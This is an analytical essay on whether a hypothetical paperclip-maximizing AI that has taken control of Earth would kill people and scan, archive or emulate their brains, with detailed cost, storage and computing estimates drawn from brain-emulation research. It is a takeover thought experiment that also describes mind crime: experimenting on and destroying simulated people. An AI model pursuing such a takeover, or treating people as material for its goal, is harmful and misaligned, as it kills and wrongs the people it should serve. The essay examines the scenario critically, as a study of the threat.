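# Scanned and simulated human minds as a resource for an optimizing agent

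## What the idea is and how to judge it

A scanned or simulated human mind is a person's brain reproduced in a computer, either as a stored record or as a running program. Nobody has yet made one. Engineers, economists and philosophers have written about the prospect since at least the 1980s, at first as something people might choose to outlive their bodies or think faster. Later authors asked whether a powerful machine with no regard for people might still copy their minds because they would be useful to it.

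Suppose a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible already controls the Earth, and courts, armies and markets no longer constrain it. The matter in about eight billion human brains could go into clips or factories for clips. The machine can discard the brains, record them first in enough detail that it might reconstruct the people later, or record them and run the records as programs, so that the people think and act inside its computers. Recording takes equipment, energy and time that could have gone into clips. Discarding the brains takes few resources, but it permanently destroys any information that exists only in them.

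The machine in this case is an optimizing agent, or optimizer, which is a system that chooses its actions by how well they serve a fixed goal. Paperclips stand in for any quantity. An instrumental resource is something an agent keeps or uses because it helps with another goal, not because the agent values it for itself. Iron ore is clearly an instrumental resource for the paperclip machine, but people dispute whether human minds are one too.

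People also have moral status, meaning they matter morally for their own sake and others can wrong them. Moral status has no weight in the optimizer's goal, so it cannot explain anything the optimizer does. It matters to the person judging the case, who has to ask separately whether a use would be worthwhile for the optimizer and whether it would be wrong.

The agent is hypothetical. No existing system controls the Earth or devotes all its resources to pursuing one fixed quantity. The thought experiment is valuable because it excludes every reason for keeping people except their usefulness.

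### A scan, an emulation and a predictive model

A machine "keeping" or "simulating" people can mean very different things, and an argument that works for one meaning often fails for another.

A scan is a record of a particular brain's structure and chemistry, detailed enough that someone hopes to run it later. The scan itself is inert. In *After Life*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1989) imagined copying a mind to "a future equivalent of magnetic tape" and reading the tape into a blank computer if the machine running that mind was destroyed. The tape is a scan until it is read into the computer. An archive is a store of such scans, or of preserved brains that nobody is running. The closest existing thing to a scan is a map of a fruit fly's brain. Max Schons reports in *Building Brains on a Computer* that scientists spent five years digitizing the wiring of all 140,000 of its neurons. Such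 a map of neurons and their connections is called a connectome. It falls short of a full scan because it does not determine many of the values that govern how each neuron behaves.

An emulation, also called an upload, is a running program that reproduces the workings of a particular brain from a scan of it. The standard account, *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), says that an emulation mimics the internal chain of causes that produces a system's outward results, whereas a simulation mimics only the results.

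They also define this formally. The brain has a state *x(t)* at time *t*. Its inputs *I* and its present state determine the next state, *x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))*, and the state determines the output, *O(t) = g(x(t))*. A second system, with its own rules *F* and *G*, simulates the first if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first only if *F* is also the same rule as *f*, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. An emulation must therefore produce its outputs in the same way as the original.

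No brain could meet the strict version of this test. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so two almost identical copies would eventually behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the noise already present in the brain. The copy would then do something the original might well have done, though perhaps not what it actually did.

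On their hypothesis, building an emulation requires a database of the brain's low-level details and the local update rules that carry it from one moment to the next, but not an understanding of how the parts add up to intelligence. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson compares this to porting software, where a programmer can move a program to a new machine without understanding it, as long as he understands the language it was written in. An optimizing agent could therefore, in principle, own a working copy of a person and still be unable to read what that person knows from the data.

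A predictive model of a person forecasts what someone would say or do without reproducing their brain. Large language models, the systems behind present-day chatbots, are a familiar example. They can finish a sentence much as a human would, but Schons points out that their architecture differs from the brain's, just as an aeroplane flies without feathers or flapping. In Moravec's essay, a household robot uses a cruder model of the mental state of the people around it to anticipate their reactions.

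Sandberg and Bostrom think it unlikely that even a very good predictive model, given enough of somebody's letters, recordings and habits, would become an emulation of that person. A brain has at least 10^14 synaptic strengths, distributed among a far larger number of possible connections, while a recording of a whole life's experience would come to less than 2 × 10^14 bits. Very many different brains could therefore fit the same record. A model could still forecast the person's behaviour extremely well, because it can ignore most of what produces that behaviour.

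An optimizer that wants to know how people behave has a reason to build a predictive model of them. For that purpose, it would need to scan them only if forecasts based on outside observation were not good enough. Similarly, an argument that an optimizer would store people in an archive does not show that anyone would later run them, because the archive could sit unused forever.

### Where the idea came from

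In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, Moravec (1986) described a robot surgeon that moves a mind from a brain into a computer. The scene became widely known through his book *Mind Children* (1988), from which he adapted *After Life*. While the patient is awake, the surgeon uses a hand covered in microscopic instruments to measure the top few millimetres of the brain, then writes a program that models that layer. The patient presses a button to let the program stand in for the tissue, and should notice no difference. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the redundant cells and moves to the next layer, until the skull is empty and the mind is running on the machine.

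Moravec meant this as a benefit to the patient, but towards the end of the essay he also treats minds as stores of useful information. He expects the same methods to work on dolphins, whales and elephants, whose brains hold "unique and hard-won information". He wants a future civilization to keep what it learns from living things in data banks spread through the universe. This is already close to the idea that an agent might record a brain for the information in it.

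A few years later, in *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec (1992) gave a reason to doubt that human minds would be very useful as working parts. He expects a transferred human to do badly in a world of programs that trade for computing time, because it would have to carry a simulated body and translate every piece of data into sights and objects. He compares it to a person in a diving suit among acrobatic dolphins. He also suggests that vast machine minds might occasionally recall the human past in such detail that the remembered people would be alive again inside the recollection. He gives no practical motive for this. It seems closer to idle interest, which a strict optimizer would not act on.

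Hanson's essay supplied the economics. His argument depends on the condition in its title, that people learn to copy brains before they learn to write human-level artificial intelligence from scratch. Uploads would then be the only software able to do most human work, making them would be profitable, and their numbers could grow as fast as factories could produce the hardware. He also warned that pirates who stole a single copy might make millions more and torture them into working as slaves. The paperclip machine does not meet Hanson's condition, because it is itself an artificial intelligence able to run a planet and therefore has at least one alternative to human labour before it scans anybody. Hanson makes a related point that people would have little reason to keep working if they owned loyal machines as capable as themselves.

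The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) begins *The Simulation Argument* with the film *The Matrix*, in which machines keep human brains in tanks to generate power. He calls this ridiculous. A living body gives back, as low-grade heat, no more energy than its food contained, so a machine that needed power would do better to burn the food. Bostrom's own argument concerns simulated people who do not know that they are simulated. He argues that either almost no civilizations reach the stage at which they could run large numbers of simulated ancestors, or almost none of those that reach it choose to, or people with experiences like ours are almost certainly living in such a simulation. The argument does not establish which of these is true. Nor does it show that an advanced agent would have a motive to simulate anybody, which anyone claiming that an optimizer would do so has to show.

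Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 report turned the engineering side into a research programme. It grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford that deliberately left aside ethics and the philosophy of mind. Sandberg and Bostrom describe brain emulation as "only a theoretical technology" and adopt the computer scientist Nick Szabo's rule that anyone proposing such a technology should list the assumptions that have not been tested in a laboratory, along with experiments that would test them. Very few claims about what a superintelligence would do with human minds come with such a list.

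Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the machine's own motives into the discussion. It gives reasons why a superintelligence, a machine that far outstrips people at almost every intellectual task, might simulate human beings. In one of them, as retold in *On mindcrime* (Thomas, 2017), the machine experiments on simulated people to learn about human psychology, at electronic speed and with whatever cruelty the experiments involve. In the version summarized in *Superintelligence 12* (Grace, 2014), the machine destroys the simulated people soon afterwards. Bostrom calls this mind crime, meaning moral harm done to minds that exist inside a computation. The EA Forum's *Malignant AI failure mode* defines the term broadly enough to cover any mistreatment of "morally relevant computational processes", whether or not they are copies of anyone.

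These works present arguments and scenarios, and none reports an experiment in which someone copied a mind and put it to use. They also rest on different assumptions. Moravec's patient and most of Hanson's uploads agree to the procedure and go on to live their own lives, which gives them a reason to pay for it. An optimizer doesn't have that reason, so it would have to benefit in some other way.

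### The order of the questions

A claim that an optimizer would keep human minds has to survive several questions, and it saves effort to take them in order.

The first question is whether anyone can capture the brain in enough detail. So far nobody has scanned a whole human brain at synaptic resolution, which is fine enough to show the individual junctions between neurons. Schons, who is optimistic about the field, treats mapping a whole mouse brain as a project still to be carried out, and a mouse has about 70 million neurons to a human's 86 billion. This is evidence against any claim about the near future, but weaker evidence against a claim about a machine that already runs the planet, which might have far better instruments. Anyone making the second claim still has to say which abilities they assume the machine has, and why.

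The next question is whether a computer can run what the scan has captured. Even a perfect record of a brain at one instant would be useless without the rules for how its state changes. The brain also learns, and responds to hormones and to cells other than neurons. Schons says a true emulation must include all of these, and finds no existing model that does.

If both answers are yes, the claim becomes one about cost. For the paperclip machine every cost is a number of clips forgone. Let *G* be the clips gained from some use of scanned minds and *C* the clips lost in scanning, storing and running them. Let *G′* and *C′* be the same quantities for the cheapest other way of doing the job. The use is worth while only if

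*G − C > 0* and *G − C > G′ − C′*.

Writers often check whether an emulation would yield more than it uses up, but forget to check whether a substitute would do better. Suppose, with invented figures, that an emulated chemist would bring in 100 paperclips and use up 60, while a purpose-built program would bring in 90 and use up 10. Running the chemist is better than doing nothing, but the optimizer would choose the program because it nets 80 clips instead of 40. For labour, the substitute may be a program like this one, and for forecasting it may be a predictive model or a library of what people have already written.

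A similar calculation applies to an archive. It uses resources now in return for the chance that the scans will be useful later, perhaps for a purpose nobody has yet thought of or in trade with another agent. Because discarding a brain is irreversible, even a small chance could justify an archive that uses few enough resources. But the expected benefit must also justify the resources used for each additional brain. An optimizer may learn a good deal about human beings from the first thousand scans and much less from the eight-billionth, so a good argument for keeping some people may be far too weak to justify keeping everyone.

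The last question is whether anyone is wronged, and by whom. An emulation would act as if it had feelings, since it would have to act like the original, but Hanson concedes that some people will doubt it feels anything. A stored scan raises a different difficulty, because it has no experiences while in storage. This question comes last because the answer depends on what the agent does with the minds, which depends on what is useful to it. The question still matters if the earlier answers are no, because an agent that never scanned a brain might still build predictive models so detailed that some of them were people. The entry on mind crime at LessWrong, a forum for discussing artificial intelligence and reasoning, notes that such a model can be a person without being the same person it predicts, which is enough for there to be a victim.

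## Scanning and storing a human brain

An adult human brain fills about 1.2 litres and has 86 billion neurons, which pass signals to one another at synapses. The number of synapses is known only roughly, and *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives a range of 100 to 1,000 trillion for the whole brain. The best count covers only the neocortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, and comes to 164 trillion, give or take 17%.

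A scan has to show which neurons each synapse joins. A synapse is 200 to 800 nanometres wide (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), but the thinnest axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, are only about 50 nanometres wide. If researchers lose track of an axon, they can't tell which neuron its synapses belong to. They therefore want images with voxels (three-dimensional pixels) 10 to 20 nanometres on a side. At 10 nanometres, a human brain contains about 1.2 × 10^21 voxels.

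### What a wiring map leaves out

An image of a synapse shows its location and size, but much less about which neurotransmitter it releases, which receptors the receiving neuron has there, or which ion channels are in the membrane. Those molecules determine how strongly a signal gets through and how readily the receiving neuron fires, so two brains with identical wiring could behave differently.

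Neurons also affect each other in ways that a map of synapses omits. Gap junctions, pores about 2 nanometres wide, let current pass directly between cells. Neuropeptides are signalling molecules that can act for much longer than ordinary neurotransmitters, because the brain has no specific mechanism for clearing them. Chemists have found between 500 and 850 peptides in the mouse brain, about half of them classical neuropeptides.

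How much of this a scan must record is an open question. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of people who work on preserving human bodies and brains for possible revival. Of the 21 who chose a standard answer, 17 agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths, not finer molecular detail. But a synapse's strength depends partly on its molecules, so this result gives only limited support to the idea that a wiring map alone is enough. Schons warns that researchers might find they need hundreds of different molecular labels to model a neuron's activity accurately.

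Researchers may be able to infer some of the missing chemistry. If a synapse's shape and cell type reliably predict its receptors, they could learn the relationship from a few well-studied brains and apply it to others. In one experiment on mouse tissue, researchers trained a program to predict the positions of several synaptic proteins from the structural image alone, and its predictions were accurate on images not used in training.

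Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic, assembled from data on many individuals. A generic brain might be enough for an optimizer to use as a worker or an experimental subject. Anyone who claims that an optimizer would store particular people has to assume a full scan of each person.

### Slicing the brain for an electron microscope

Nearly all existing maps at synaptic resolution come from electron microscopes. The laboratory pumps chemicals through the brain to fix its structure, then stains the tissue with a heavy metal such as osmium to make the cell membranes visible. A diamond knife cuts the tissue into slices, usually 30 to 100 nanometres thick. The microscope either passes a beam of electrons through each slice or sweeps the beam over its surface. Software aligns the images, follows each neuron from slice to slice and marks the synapses. People then correct mistakes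 in the tracing.

The resolution is more than good enough, but the process is slow. The fastest machines split the beam into 91 smaller ones and can record 3.6 billion voxels a second in bursts. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that sample changes and downtime reduce the rate to between 100 and 200 million voxels a second. At 200 million, twenty machines would take about four years to image a mouse brain, or 80 microscope-years. A human brain is about 2,400 times larger and would take roughly 190,000 microscope-years. Zanichelli and colleagues also cite a separate estimate of 30,000 microscopes running for a decade, or 300,000 microscope-years, so the order of magnitude is probably right.

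The largest piece of human brain imaged this way is about one cubic millimetre of cortex, removed during epilepsy surgery. It produced 1.4 petabytes (1,400 terabytes) of images. Software found about 16,000 cells and 150 million synapses, but the first release contained only 104 corrected cells. Expert reviewers needed more than three and a half hours to correct each neuron, and at that rate checking a whole brain would take about 300 billion hours. The Allen Institute, which took part in a similar project, says that mapping one cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex took seven years, although that project also recorded how the neurons fired.

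Tracing axons is hard because even rare mistakes add up. An axon one millimetre long crosses 50,000 slices if each slice is 20 nanometres thick. If the software loses the axon once in every 100,000 slices on average, it will go wrong on about 39% of such axons, and each time it may assign all the synapses beyond that point to the wrong neuron.

The software is improving quickly. A Google Research program called PATHFINDER reportedly let people check 84 times as much tissue per hour, though only on high-quality images. An artificial intelligence able to run a planet could presumably do all the checking. It would still have to cut the tissue and pass a beam over every part of it, so better software cannot remove the 190,000 microscope-years of scanning.

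### Swelling the tissue instead

Expansion microscopy enlarges brain tissue so that an ordinary light microscope can show its fine details. Light microscopes blur together points less than about 250 nanometres apart. A laboratory embeds a thin section of tissue in a gel that swells in water, breaks down the structures that hold the tissue rigid, and adds water. If the gel stretches evenly by a factor of 16, two points that were 20 nanometres apart end up 320 nanometres apart, and the microscope can separate them. The volume grows by 16 cubed, or about 4,100, so a whole human brain would become nearly five cubic metres of gel.

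The method can also show some of the chemistry that electron microscopes miss, because researchers can wash the gel with fluorescent antibodies that each stick to one kind of protein. In 2025, Tavakoli and colleagues published a technique called LICONN, which they used to trace neurons in mouse cortex and mark excitatory synapses, inhibitory synapses and gap junctions in the same tissue. Its resolution was about 20 nanometres across and 50 in depth. Another group has labelled more than 20 proteins in a single specimen, but this takes repeated rounds of staining and imaging, which lengthen the scan.

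LICONN needed 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. At that speed, one microscope would image about 1.3 cubic millimetres a year, and a human brain would take about 900,000 microscope-years, several times longer than with the best electron microscopes. But LICONN used a standard light microscope that was not built for speed. Another system, ExA-SPIM, records 946 million voxels a second, compared with LICONN's 17 million. If a laboratory could image LICONN's tissue at ExA-SPIM's speed, a whole brain would take about 16,000 microscope-years.

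Nobody has yet combined the two. ExA-SPIM reached that speed at a resolution of 250 nanometres at best, which is far too coarse to trace every neuron. No laboratory has tried expanding anything close to a whole human brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues list uneven swelling, distortion and differences between batches as unsolved problems. The estimate of 16,000 microscope-years is therefore a reasonable target for engineers, but current equipment cannot achieve it.

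Some researchers hope to make tracing easier by giving each neuron its own combination of marker proteins, called a barcode. Software can then match two pieces of the same neuron even if the tissue between them is missing. But the neurons have to make these proteins while they are alive, using genes delivered by a virus, so an optimizer that used barcodes would have to infect people before killing them. One of the better viruses for injection into the bloodstream reaches only 5 to 20% of the cells in the brain.

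### What one brain would cost

The first complete connectome, of a worm with about 300 neurons, cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron in today's money. Recent work on zebrafish larvae has brought this down to about $100. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the same research project, projects about $1 by 2030. Mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion at $100 per neuron and $86 billion at $1. The summary accordingly sets its feasibility thresholds at budgets of $1 billion for a mouse and $100 billion for a human.

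The downward trend is real, but the evidence for it comes from a handful of projects on very small brains. Mammalian neurons are larger and branch more, and Schons puts the cost of checking a single rodent neuron at about $1,000. He also cites a 2023 report in which the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and checking the tracing another $7–21 billion.

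In 2026 Schons gave much lower figures, assuming that software will soon do nearly all of the checking. He expects the first mouse connectome to cost a few hundred million dollars. Multiplying by a thousand gives about $100 billion for the first human connectome, and tens of billions for each later one because the microscopes would already be paid for.

An estimate of $100 billion for scanning by electron microscope is near the low end of the rough range implied by equipment prices. An advanced electron microscope costs between $0.5 million and $10 million, and maintaining it for three to five years costs about the same again. If each machine lasts four years, 190,000 microscope-years require about 48,000 machines, for a total of roughly $50 billion to $950 billion. Zanichelli and colleagues also report running costs of $1,000 to $5,000 an hour at today's facilities. At those rates, the same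 scan would cost at least $1.7 trillion.

Expansion microscopy would be much cheaper than electron microscopy if the fast version worked. An ExA-SPIM system costs $175,000 to $250,000, so 16,000 of them, enough to scan one brain in a year, would cost up to $4 billion. That excludes gel work, staining, computing and the people or robots to do it all. The total could easily be several times higher, but it would probably still be well below the cost of using electron microscopes.

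### From images to a usable record

At two bytes per voxel, the raw images of one human brain would fill about 2.4 zettabytes. That is 15% of the world's digital storage, which Zanichelli and colleagues put at around 16 zettabytes in 2025. One compression method shrinks electron microscope images by a factor of up to 128 without harming the tracing, and at that rate the images would fill about 19 exabytes. Moving the data is not a serious obstacle either. Imaging a brain over a year would produce about 600 terabits a second before compression, and Google has reported networks inside its data centres that carry more than 20 times as much.

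Once software has traced the neurons, the agent could delete the images and keep only a list of neurons and synapses. The neurons themselves need little storage. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo, allows about 1,000 bits per neuron for its firing threshold, ion channels and other settings, or roughly 11 terabytes in total.

Synapses take up far more storage. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes 37 bits, so 20 bytes per synapse leaves room for that label and for the synapse's position, strength and main receptors. At that size, 150 trillion synapses need 3 petabytes. If the true number is 1,000 trillion, they need 20 petabytes. The 20 bytes are an assumption, because nobody knows how much detail a working emulation needs. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend keeping the raw images of early scans for this reason. An agent that deletes them without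 knowing which details matter may lose some that the emulation needs.

### Why the brain has to be dead

Both methods destroy the brain. No known instrument can record every synapse in a living brain, mostly because of physical limits. Light scatters in tissue, so even the best microscopes can image only about a millimetre into a living mouse brain, while a human brain is more than nine centimetres deep. Functional MRI covers the whole brain, but each measurement averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons. Electrodes can record single neurons but have to be pushed through tissue to reach them, and surgeons using the densest probes have recorded about 100 human neurons at once.

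X-rays look more promising because they pass through thick tissue and could in theory resolve details of about 10 nanometres. But that figure is for frozen samples, and radiation damage sets the limit. A dose high enough to show every synapse would probably destroy living cells.

A living brain also keeps changing. Some synapses change within minutes, so a scan that took months would record different parts of the brain at different times. Fixing the tissue stops these changes.

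Even Moravec's robot surgeon destroys the brain as it works. A far more capable agent might find a harmless method, but scattering and radiation damage would affect its instruments too, so anyone who assumes a harmless scan should explain how the information gets out of the skull.

Killing people would not matter to the paperclip machine, but it could scan each brain only once. If it later found that it should have recorded another receptor, it could not scan the brain again.

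### Preserving brains to scan later

The agent could postpone the choice by storing the brains themselves. Biostasis preserves people in the hope that someone can revive them later. Its practitioners use two main techniques, sometimes together. Chemical preservation uses aldehydes such as formaldehyde, which bind proteins together and hold the tissue's structure in place. Cold preservation replaces much of the tissue's water with a kind of antifreeze, to try to keep ice crystals from tearing the cells, and cools the tissue until decay practically stops.

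Laboratories begin every scan by fixing the brain chemically, and they can then wait as long as they like before imaging it. An optimizer could therefore fix and store brains without building any microscopes. If it ever needed the scans, it could make them with whatever instruments it had invented by then.

It is hard to know whether preservation worked. Researchers have preserved and revived small worms, but never a mammal, so they have to judge by indirect signs. McKenzie and colleagues asked 22 practitioners which signs would make them at least 95% confident that a brain still held the information behind someone's identity and most of their memories. Most chose traceable connections between neurons, while four said that no indirect sign would convince them. One wanted an experiment showing that preserved connections go together with preserved memories in mammals, which seems the right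 test. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that practitioners are likely to be more optimistic than other scientists.

Speed also matters, because brain cells start to break down when blood stops flowing. The survey asked how long it would take, if cooling began within minutes, before even a perfect future technology could no longer trace 95% of synapses back to their neurons. Most respondents put the point at which this was as likely as not between three hours and five days. This wide range suggests that nobody really knows, and several respondents relied on the same study of rats.

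The practitioners named three likely reasons that biostasis fails today: poor preservation even in ideal conditions, patients too far away for help to arrive in time, and badly performed procedures. An agent that controlled the planet could largely eliminate the last two. It could also start the procedure before death, as laboratories do with animals, since it would not care about consent or waiting for a doctor to declare someone dead. It would still have to solve the problem of poor preservation in ideal conditions.

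### An archive of everyone

Suppose the optimizer wants to keep all 8.2 billion people. The table uses the figures above, including the untested fast version of expansion microscopy.

| | One person | 8.2 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Preserved brain | 1.2 litres | about 10 million cubic metres |
| Raw images, uncompressed | 2.4 zettabytes | about 2 × 10^31 bytes |
| Record of neurons and synapses | 3 petabytes | about 25 yottabytes (2.5 × 10^25 bytes) |
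| Scanning time | 16,000 microscope-years | about 1.3 × 10^14 microscope-years |

Twenty-five yottabytes is about 1,500 times the world's storage in 2025, but only a hundred 30-terabyte drives per person. Storing one person's record would cost $60,000 at an assumed price of $20 a terabyte, and capturing it would cost billions of dollars. Keeping everyone's raw images would take more than a billion times the world's present storage.

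Scanning time is a much harder problem. A billion microscopes running continuously would need about 131,000 years to scan everyone. To finish within a century, the optimizer would have to build 1.3 trillion microscopes, or 160 per person scanned. A million microscopes could scan a thousand people in 16 years.

Storing preserved brains would be easier still. Packed without containers, 8.2 billion brains would fill a cube about 214 metres on a side. The optimizer would also need containers, chemicals and perhaps cooling, and it would have to treat each brain soon after blood stopped flowing to it. If it wanted to keep everyone, it would probably preserve all the brains first and scan only those it found a use for.

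Imaging would have to get much faster for a complete set of scans to become practical. With a billion microscopes and a hundred years, the optimizer could spend only about 12 microscope-years on each brain. The fast version of expansion microscopy, which nobody has built yet, would take 1,300 times as long.

X-rays might provide some of the improvement. Researchers at a group of roughly ten synchrotrons, large machines that produce very bright X-rays, have imaged tissue at one cubic millimetre a minute and hope to reach 12. At that speed, scanning a human brain would take about ten weeks. But their voxels are 300 nanometres wide, with 27,000 times the volume of a 10-nanometre voxel, and they have no plans to resolve individual synapses. Another proposal is to expand the tissue before imaging it with X-rays, but this has not yet been done.

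Using larger voxels would also save time. At 25 nanometres a brain contains about one-sixteenth as many voxels as at 10, but the thinnest axons would then be only two voxels wide, and the software would lose track of them more often. Molecular labels add time, because each extra round of staining means imaging the tissue again. Researchers could save a great deal of work by finding out which molecules they can safely ignore. The practical way to do that is to scan small brains, such as those of flies and fish, simulate them, and see which omissions change the simulated animal's behaviour.

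## Turning a scan into a running mind

The first complete connectome, of the millimetre-long worm *C. elegans*, dates from 1986. The worm's 300 neurons are few enough for a home computer to simulate, but forty years later nobody has a digital worm that can do most of what a real one does. Schons, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, acknowledges that critics cite this record as evidence against the field. He replies that researchers now have much richer data, including complete maps of insect brains.

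A wiring map leaves out much of what determines how signals travel. In 2023, Randi and colleagues activated neurons in the worm's head with light and recorded how the others responded, measuring 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often did not follow the map, because neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they have no synapse with.

To make a scan run, engineers have to add equations for each type of neuron and synapse, then fill in the numbers. These include the voltage at which a neuron fires, how quickly its voltage fades, and how much each synapse adds to it. Engineers can infer some numbers from the scan, measure others in living tissue, and adjust the rest until the model's activity matches recordings from real animals. But Zanichelli and colleagues warn that recordings alone often can't determine the numbers. Two models can fit the same recordings and still behave differently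 in situations nobody recorded.

### Fast signals and slow changes

An emulation has to work out, millisecond by millisecond, which neurons fire and how their signals affect other neurons. Physiologists understand these fast dynamics fairly well. They have tested equations for the electrical behaviour of neurons for decades, and even simplified versions reproduce the firing of real neurons where there are recordings to check them against.

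An emulation also has to change with experience. Synapses grow stronger or weaker over minutes and hours, and neurons form new synapses and lose old ones over days and weeks. The rules that govern these changes are poorly understood.

Suppose someone scans a chemist and runs the scan with the fast dynamics but no update rules. She might recognize her laboratory, answer questions from what she knew on the day of the scan, and seem quite normal for a few minutes. But she couldn't remember the conversation the next day, learn to use a new instrument or build on yesterday's results. An operator could restart her from the scan for every question, and to her each question would be the first. That might be enough for an optimizer that only needed her existing knowledge, but it would be useless for a month-long research project.

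Update rules are hard to discover because researchers need to see the same synapse before and after it changes. Scanning destroys the tissue, so it shows each synapse only once. Neurons grown in a dish are easier to measure, but the stimulation they receive there may be quite unlike the activity of a living brain.

Small errors in these rules could matter a lot. Benzodiazepine sedatives make it harder to form memories, and common antidepressants change how people process emotion. Lost sleep also weakens memory, partly by interfering with protein production. The fast dynamics seem more robust, since people who lose large parts of the brain to injury or surgery can often still think and talk.

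An optimizer could attack the problem by running a huge number of experiments in which it grows human neurons, stimulates them in a known way, preserves them after a set time and records how their molecules have changed. By a rough estimate, each measurement would cost $30 to $100. A million would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion. Nobody knows how many would be needed. The neurons take one to three months to mature, so each round of experiments takes at least that long, however much the optimizer spends.

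The optimizer would probably have to do most of this work only once, because people differ mainly in how their brains are wired, and the rules by which their synapses change are probably much more alike. With billions of brains to choose from, the work per person could be tiny.

### How much detail is enough

Sandberg and Bostrom divide possible emulations into eleven levels, each more detailed than the one before.

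| Level | What the program keeps track of |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | Mental functions, brain regions, or the average activity of groups of neurons |
| 4 | When each neuron fires, and the state of each synapse |
| 5 | The above, plus ion channels, currents and voltages |
| 6 | The above, plus concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites |
| 7 | The above, plus concentrations of proteins and the activity of genes |
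| 8–9 | The above, plus how proteins join together and where they are in the cell |
| 10 | The behaviour of single molecules |
| 11 | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

Most of the experts at their 2007 workshop expected an emulation to need level 4, 5 or 6. Two thought a coarser model might be enough, and two suspected that the first emulations would need some elements from level 8 or 9. The poll was informal, and nobody has yet run the experiments that would settle the question.

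These estimates all depend on scale separation. An engineer can predict what a computer will calculate without following its electrons, because small differences in their motion don't change the answer. But in a turbulent fluid, tiny disturbances grow until they change the whole flow. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that if brains resemble turbulence at every level, whole brain emulation is infeasible. They also cite an experiment in which stimulating a single neuron influenced an animal's decision. That result rules out some models that average over groups of neurons, but a level 4 model already follows every neuron. The greater worry is that single molecules might often have similar effects.

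The computing required rises steeply with the level. Schons says a digital neuron and its synapses usually need 1 to 10 million operations a second. For 86 billion neurons, that comes to roughly 10^17 to 10^18 operations a second, which is a fair guide to level 4. A more detailed model by Zanichelli and colleagues, close to level 5, needs 1.4 × 10^19.

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, concludes that emulation is unlikely to be feasible if it takes more than about 10^33 instructions a second, which he associates roughly with level 7. His model caps a project's computing budget at $1 billion, and an optimizer that owned the planet could spend much more. But 10^33 is about 70 trillion times the figure for the level 5 model, and even a planet's resources might not be enough.

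Bartol and colleagues (2025) simulated one chain of chemical reactions in a dendritic spine, the tiny bump on a neuron where a synapse usually sits, by tracking individual molecules. Simulating ten seconds of activity, involving about 1,000 molecules, took about 2,400 processor-core-hours. Running that one spine in real time would take more than 800,000 cores, if the work could be divided among them, and a human brain has about 170 trillion synapses. An optimizer could use simulations like this to discover update rules, but it couldn't run a whole person this way.

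### From operations to chips

In the 1.4 × 10^19 case, the program splits each neuron into five connected compartments, each with its own voltage, and updates everything 10,000 times a second. Each neuron needs 3.45 million operations a second, for a total of 3 × 10^17 across all neurons. Each synapse needs only 80,000, but synapses are so numerous that they account for 98% of the operations.

The H100, an Nvidia AI chip, can do about 67 trillion operations a second on this kind of problem. Its fastest circuits are of little use here because they multiply large, regular grids of numbers, while the connections in a brain are sparse and irregular. At 67 trillion operations a second per chip, simulating one person would take about 209,000 chips. Reading every synapse from memory 10,000 times a second would take about nine million.

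Most of this work is unnecessary, because neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second on average, and between signals a synapse's state fades along a known curve. An event-driven simulation can wait until a signal arrives and then calculate all the fading at once. For a synapse that receives one signal a second, this takes about 100 operations a second instead of 80,000. The total falls from 1.4 × 10^19 to about 3.2 × 10^17 operations a second, nearly all of them for neurons. Sending signals between chips would reduce the saving, so the realistic gain is between tenfold and fiftyfold.

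Event-driven simulation doesn't reduce the memory needed, because the program still has to keep the state of every synapse ready for the next signal. Including the extra variables needed for learning, those states take up about 3 to 5 petabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so 3.5 petabytes would fill about 44,000 of them. With event-driven simulation, the calculations would need only about 5,000. Memory is also the limit for a simulated mouse brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that one modern chip could do the calculations, but the model would need 1 to 2 terabytes of memory and the chip has 288 gigabytes.

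Running one person's emulated mind would take 10,000 to 40,000 H100-class chips, according to a 2026 estimate, with 20,000 as the central figure. The lower numbers depend on deleting many of the weakest synapses, possibly up to 90% of them. Nobody has tested what this would do to an emulated mind, and weak synapses might matter for memory, so 40,000 is the safer figure for now.

According to one forecast, the world's AI chips will be equivalent to 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. If each person took 20,000 H100s to run, those chips could run 2,000 people if they did nothing else. Running all 8.2 billion people at once would take about four million times as many chips. An optimizer could build more chips, but it would then make fewer paperclips, so it would have a strong reason to run only the people it had a use for.

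Electricity would add to the cost. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 20,000 would use about 14 megawatts, while a living brain runs on about 20 watts. The first emulations use far more energy than a brain in most of Sandberg's scenarios, though better chips would narrow the gap.

### What limits the speed

With 20,000 chips, an emulation might run at up to about five times human speed. Each step covers 100 microseconds of brain time, and every chip has to finish its share before any can start the next step. The chips therefore have 100 microseconds for each step at human speed and 20 microseconds at five times human speed.

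Each chip would need 11 microseconds per step to update its roughly 4.3 million neurons. At five times human speed, a step lasts 20 microseconds, which leaves 9 for synapses and for exchanging signals. At ten times, a step lasts 10 microseconds, which is too short for the neurons alone. Doubling the number of chips would cut the neuron calculation to about 6 microseconds, so an optimizer could gain some speed that way. But at a hundred times human speed, a step would last one microsecond, about as long as a single message takes to cross the network and return, and adding chips wouldn't shorten that trip.

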